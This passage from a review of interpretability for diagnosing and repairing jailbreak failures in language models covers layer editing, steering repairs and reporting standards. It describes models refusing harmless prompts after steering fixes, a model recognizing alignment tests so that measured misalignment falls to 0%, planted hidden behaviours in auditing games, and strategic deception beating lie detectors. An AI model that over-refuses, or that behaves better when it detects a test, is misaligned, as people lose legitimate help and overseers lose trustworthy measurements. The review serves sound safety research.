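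Later results support the general idea and show other ways to use it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered the safety training data. Its measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. The training did not use examples designed to switch mid-reply.

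*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can reveal harm even deep into a harmful reply. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A developer could therefore insert those tokens during a reply and check for harm there, instead of retraining the model to stop on its own.

### Finding the cause without finding the place to fix it

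Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best repair comes from changing the part of the network where an investigator located the problem. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", and patched in activations from a normal run to see which layers restored the correct answer. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

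The edits did not work better at the layers where patching suggested the fact was stored. At layer 6, the default choice for this editing method, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

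Those percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is. The edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for patching to explain. However, the researchers also found no relationship when they used other models, editing methods and measures of success. They then designed an editing task to resemble the patching experiment as closely as possible. Patching results were somewhat related to success on that task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the patching results to choose a layer.

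One possible reason is that patching shows where information passes during a run, while an edit can override that information at any point along its path. If so, an accurate explanation of where a failure began would not show which layer is best to change, and a successful repair would not confirm the explanation.

Attempts to repair reasoning errors have had mixed results. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied models that change a correct answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Fine-tuning only the layers identified as responsible fixed 11.3% of failures in Llama 3. Steering fixed 12.2% in Llama 3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Editing Qwen's weights made things slightly worse, and most of the edited model's outputs were malformed. Failures that depended on a few layers were the easiest to repair, but nearly nine in ten of those remained.

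*RESCUE* (2026) had more success with maths errors, and compared its fix with LoRA, a common lightweight form of fine-tuning. The method looks for a small set of weights, about 1.5% of those eligible, whose removal corrects the model's mistakes, and then trains only those weights. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% after LoRA. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 73% to 77%, while LoRA reduced it to 50%. That large a drop suggests LoRA was poorly suited to this data or badly tuned, so the 3-point advantage on Qwen is probably the more realistic estimate.

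These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who chose a layer because it seemed to carry a fact. RESCUE instead chooses weights by whether changing them corrects the error. For repairing a model, the effect of a trial change seems to be a better guide than the location of the information.

### Side effects of activation-level repairs

A developer can also steer the model towards refusal whenever it runs, without changing its weights. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how precisely such repairs work. They collected 400 confirmed jailbreak failures, 50 from each of eight open models. For each failure, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared either its structure or its most alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the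 harmless ones.

They tested four steering methods. AST always pushes the model towards refusal, and CAST does so only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to a signal of harm, while AlphaSteer learns a push designed not to affect harmless requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

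| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

CAST barely changed the MMLU score, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless prompts. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B still answered 95.8% of the harmless prompts but lost 10 points on MMLU. The worst case was AST on Gemma 3 4B, where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%.

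The type of mistake also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as the jailbreak, and rarely refused those that only shared its words. The form of the request apparently triggered the fix. Claude v1.3 made the same mistake when it refused a harmless request in a role-play prompt, although in that case the mistake came from training.

Canesse and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on the same failures, so their results do not show that training would have done less damage. Refusal training can also make a model too cautious, as it did with Mistral in the ReFAT experiments. Mistral answered 88.4% of risky-sounding harmless requests after either ordinary refusal training or ReFAT, but ReFAT stopped many more attacks. Fine-tuning the PatchBench models on half of their failures, then testing them on the other half and on the same harmless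 prompts, would provide the missing comparison.

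## How an explanation can reassure falsely

A developer who has an explanation for a failure and a repair that seems to work will usually stop investigating. If the explanation is wrong or covers only part of the failure, the model stays unsafe and nobody is looking for the rest of the problem. Anthropic's July account of the attacks on real systems, which it later withdrew, gave this kind of reassurance by describing the attacks as mostly an operational failure.

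### Convincing results from random networks

An interpretability method should give different results for a trained network and for one with random weights, because only the trained network has learned anything. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. These maps often look right because they highlight the object a person would point to. But some kinds barely changed when the researchers randomized the weights in layers of the network, so those maps must have reflected the image more than anything the classifier had learned. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites this result as evidence against saliency maps.

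Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They copied each model, replaced the copy's weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained SAEs on both the originals and the copies. For 100 latents from each SAE, another language model read text that activated the latent and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked words in other text had really activated the latent. Researchers often measure how interpretable an SAE's latents are by scoring how well a model makes these judgments.

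In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained originals. A random network still processes the same word in a consistent way, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single word. "Active on the word 'Tuesday'" is an easy description to write and to check. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a different random starting activation, the scores fell to about chance.

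Latents from trained models may still be meaningful. In the smallest models, the scores did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models this number tended to rise in later layers, as it would if those latents stood for more abstract ideas, while latents in the random copies mostly kept responding to one or a few words. An investigator who finds a latent for harmful requests should therefore check that it is active on harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and inactive on harmless requests that contain alarming words.

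Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline, but randomizing the weights also destroys the red-team failure being explained. Shuffling the labels, as in the control task for probes, is a more practical control. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation for the difference between two arbitrary groups of transcripts, the original explanation deserves little trust.

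The choice of text can mislead as well. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron. On another data set, the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentence. Anyone who labels a latent from ordinary web text should check the label on transcripts like the one that contains the failure.

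### Several explanations for one network

An explanation can pass strict causal tests and still have rivals that pass them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough for them to check huge numbers of possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute XOR:

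| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could use either of two methods to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It could compute "at least one" and "not both", then output 1 if both conditions hold. Or it could compute "only the first" and "only the second", then output 1 if either holds. The two methods give identical answers through different intermediate steps.

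The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could reproduce its output on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a series of logical steps. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps. To test a match, they swapped the neurons' values between runs and checked that the output changed as the procedure implied. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure. By this test, the network was running both procedures, each in more than one place.

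The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These networks are far simpler than language models, and the problem may be less severe in a model that uses the same neurons for many things. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also consider whether it matters, since a developer can use either of two explanations that give the same predictions about every prompt and every repair, just as physicists can use either of two equivalent formulations of classical mechanics.

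When two explanations of a failure disagree about new cases, it matters which one is right. If every successful role-play prompt is both fictional and long, the cause could be too little fiction in safety training, or the model could be failing to detect harm in long prompts. Testing a short fictional prompt and a long factual one would separate the two explanations, but testing more long stories would not.

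### Flaws that an investigation misses

Lindsey and colleagues, who built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, warn that failing to find a hidden flaw with their method would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model is safe. They think there would be a significant chance that they had missed the flaw.

The effect of a clean result is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful tendency, and an investigation would detect the tendency a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance that the model has the tendency becomes

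(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

If the investigation could detect the tendency 95% of the time, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 1%. So a developer who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how reassuring the result is.

Auditing games provide an estimate of the detection rate. In AuditBench, the best tools led to a correct guess in at most 58% of runs. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance in the example from 20% to about 10%. Even this reduction is probably too optimistic, because the agent had ten guesses per run and a developer would not know which to believe. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones.

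Methods based on SAEs or transcoders can also miss flaws because they study a substitute for the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that two networks can produce the same output through different computations. The substitute may therefore lack a mechanism that the model has, or contain an extra one. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the substitute, the model may still have one.

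An SAE can miss a harmful mechanism completely and still have good average accuracy. Suppose it leaves only 5% of the variation in a model's activations unexplained. A mechanism that is active on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect that average, so investigators should measure the error on the failing prompts themselves.

Ordinary behavioural tests can also reassure falsely, and interpretability can sometimes reveal this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of steering, but the original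 0% clearly overstated how safe the model was.

### Selected cases and checks that cannot fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of prompts, and they describe the cases they published as a biased sample. A published case can show that a mechanism exists without showing how common it is. For example, they found that Claude can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or their tools may have missed the features.

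Someone who reads only about the failures a team managed to explain can't estimate how many failures an explanation covers. Suppose a team studies 40 jailbreaks, explains ten and publishes the clearest three. If the other 30 share a cause that the method cannot detect, a repair based on the published cases will leave most of the jailbreaks working. The team should report all 40. It is even better to choose the cases at random before anyone knows which will be easy to explain.

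Validation experiments can also look stricter than they are. Lindsey and colleagues checked a graph by changing some features and measuring the effect on others. Their procedure held activations up to a chosen layer at set values, which guaranteed that the direct effects on features before that layer would match the graph. They acknowledge that this part of the validation is trivial, and they give most weight to changes in the model's output. An experiment tests an explanation only if some possible result would count against it, so an investigator can write down such a result before starting.

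### The dispute over interpretability's reliability

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these problems come from a mistaken goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would need a model that large. A short explanation also tends to leave out unusual cases, which often carry the risks.

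Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's track record, and conclude that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that were involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components performed less well, so other parts of the model must also have contributed. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

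A model's size is a strong argument against trying to explain the entire model, but a weaker one against trying to explain a single failure. To explain why Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function, investigators needed to know what caused the error on some prompts and not others, and could ignore everything that stayed the same. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer because red-teamers deliberately search for them. A rule that accurately describes how a model handles ordinary harmful requests may be least accurate on the jailbreaks the developer needs to understand.

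Hendrycks and Hiscott favour one way of looking inside models, representation engineering, which uses patterns across many neurons to detect and change a model's characteristics. Much of the work on refusal directions also fits that description, so the dispute is partly about which kind of interpretability deserves the most effort. Their article appeared in May 2025, before interpretability helped correct the tests of Sonnet 4.5.

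Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, now has similar doubts. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. If Nanda is right, examining a model's internals cannot by itself certify that the model is safe.

The DeepMind team's answer is to apply incomplete understanding to narrower problems and test whether it helps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. The researchers cite their own work on SAEs as a warning. They spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which SAEs reconstruct activations, but it was unclear what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more by testing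 a prediction that classifiers built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things about a model, but gave them lower priority.

Good results on a proxy task can be falsely reassuring. The researchers imagine a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still fail on a model that deceives strategically. The researchers therefore recommend repeatedly asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

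Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This requires researchers to state which assumptions must hold for the result to carry over. The demand is reasonable when a developer plans to rely on the explanation, but in early exploration researchers may not yet know the relevant assumptions.

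### Stating a claim with its conditions

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly which quantity they measured, what they changed, and which alternatives their evidence cannot exclude. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. The table applies this to refusal.

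| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activation changes the refusal rate | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one successful jailbreak | The change would have stopped that jailbreak | The same change would stop other jailbreaks |

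Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims the hardest to verify. Unlike doctors, who cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, investigators of a language model can rerun a prompt with the same random choices and a single activation changed. But rerunning the prompt this way can't establish whether the activation represents the concept named in the explanation.

Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers for overstatement. They found that 47 to 54% could be read as stronger than the evidence, depending on how they treated certain conventional phrases. A typical example was a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit", although it had not ruled out others. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space was probably not the reason.

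These figures are rough. A language model made the original classifications with some human checking, and when seven models classified the same claims with identical instructions, the share they judged overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. The survey also counted "encodes" as one of the strongest claims, although the paper's checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues say the survey measures the risk of misreading and should not be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Still, a developer who takes "the circuit" literally may not look for the backup components that can keep a failure going after a repair.

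### What a report should contain

A report on a failure should let other people judge how much of the failure the investigators have explained. The table shows entries for the role-play jailbreak. It reuses the earlier invented rates for the prompts with and without the character, and its other results are also invented.

| Contents | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour rate with an interval | Harmful answers in 24 of 30 samples (63–90%), and in 6 of 30 without the character (10–37%) |
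| Rival hypotheses tested | 22 of 30 after shortening the prompt, and 23 of 30 after moving the request to the start |
| An intervention inside the model | 12 of 30 after restoring the harm signal to its level on the plain request, and 23 of 30 after a random change of the same size |
| Predictions on unseen cases | 75 of 100 correct with the explanation |
| Transcript-only comparison | 69 of 100 correct from the transcripts alone |
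| Share left unexplained | 25% of the original rate |
| Limits of the claim | One model version, English prompts, one kind of role-play |

The first two entries suggest that the character matters much more than the prompt's length or the position of the request. But with 30 samples each, the investigators could easily have missed small effects of length and position. If they changed only one feature at a time, they also need to test combinations of features. The intervention supports the claim that the character works partly by weakening the harm signal, provided the investigators have ruled out a dormant pathway.

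The predictions test something else, which is whether the explanation tells a reader more than the transcript does. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The difference here is 75% − 69%, or 6 percentage points. If the two groups worked on separate sets of 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18 points, so the explanation may have added nothing. That would be unsurprising given the null result for tools that read activations. A larger test might find a benefit, but until one does, the developer has no good reason to prefer the explanation to a careful reading of the transcripts.

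To calculate the share left unexplained, the investigators divide the behaviour rate without the supposed cause by the rate with it, which gives 20% / 80% = 25%. Because the samples are small, the true share could be from about 12% to 52%. A repair aimed only at the character might therefore leave half of the failures unfixed. The calculation also applies only to this cause. If several causes can each produce the failure alone, their separate shares need not add up to 100%.

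Barez and colleagues recommend further checks on whether the finding is stable and specific. Investigators should repeat the analysis with different random seeds, reasonable changes to the settings, and paraphrased prompts, and report which findings still hold. They should also measure how the intervention affects unrelated behaviour. If restoring the harm signal makes the model refuse harmless fiction as often as harmful fiction, the intervention may only be making the model more cautious. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report unfavourable measurements as well as favourable ones. They concede that a full evaluation can be very expensive and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

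A developer does not need all of this for every minor failure, but the report should at least state which claim the evidence supports. The entries above would support the claim that the character raises the rate of harmful answers in this model. They would not support the claim that safety training contained too little fiction, because nobody tested the training. A developer who plans to add more fiction to the training data and then close the case needs evidence for that second claim.
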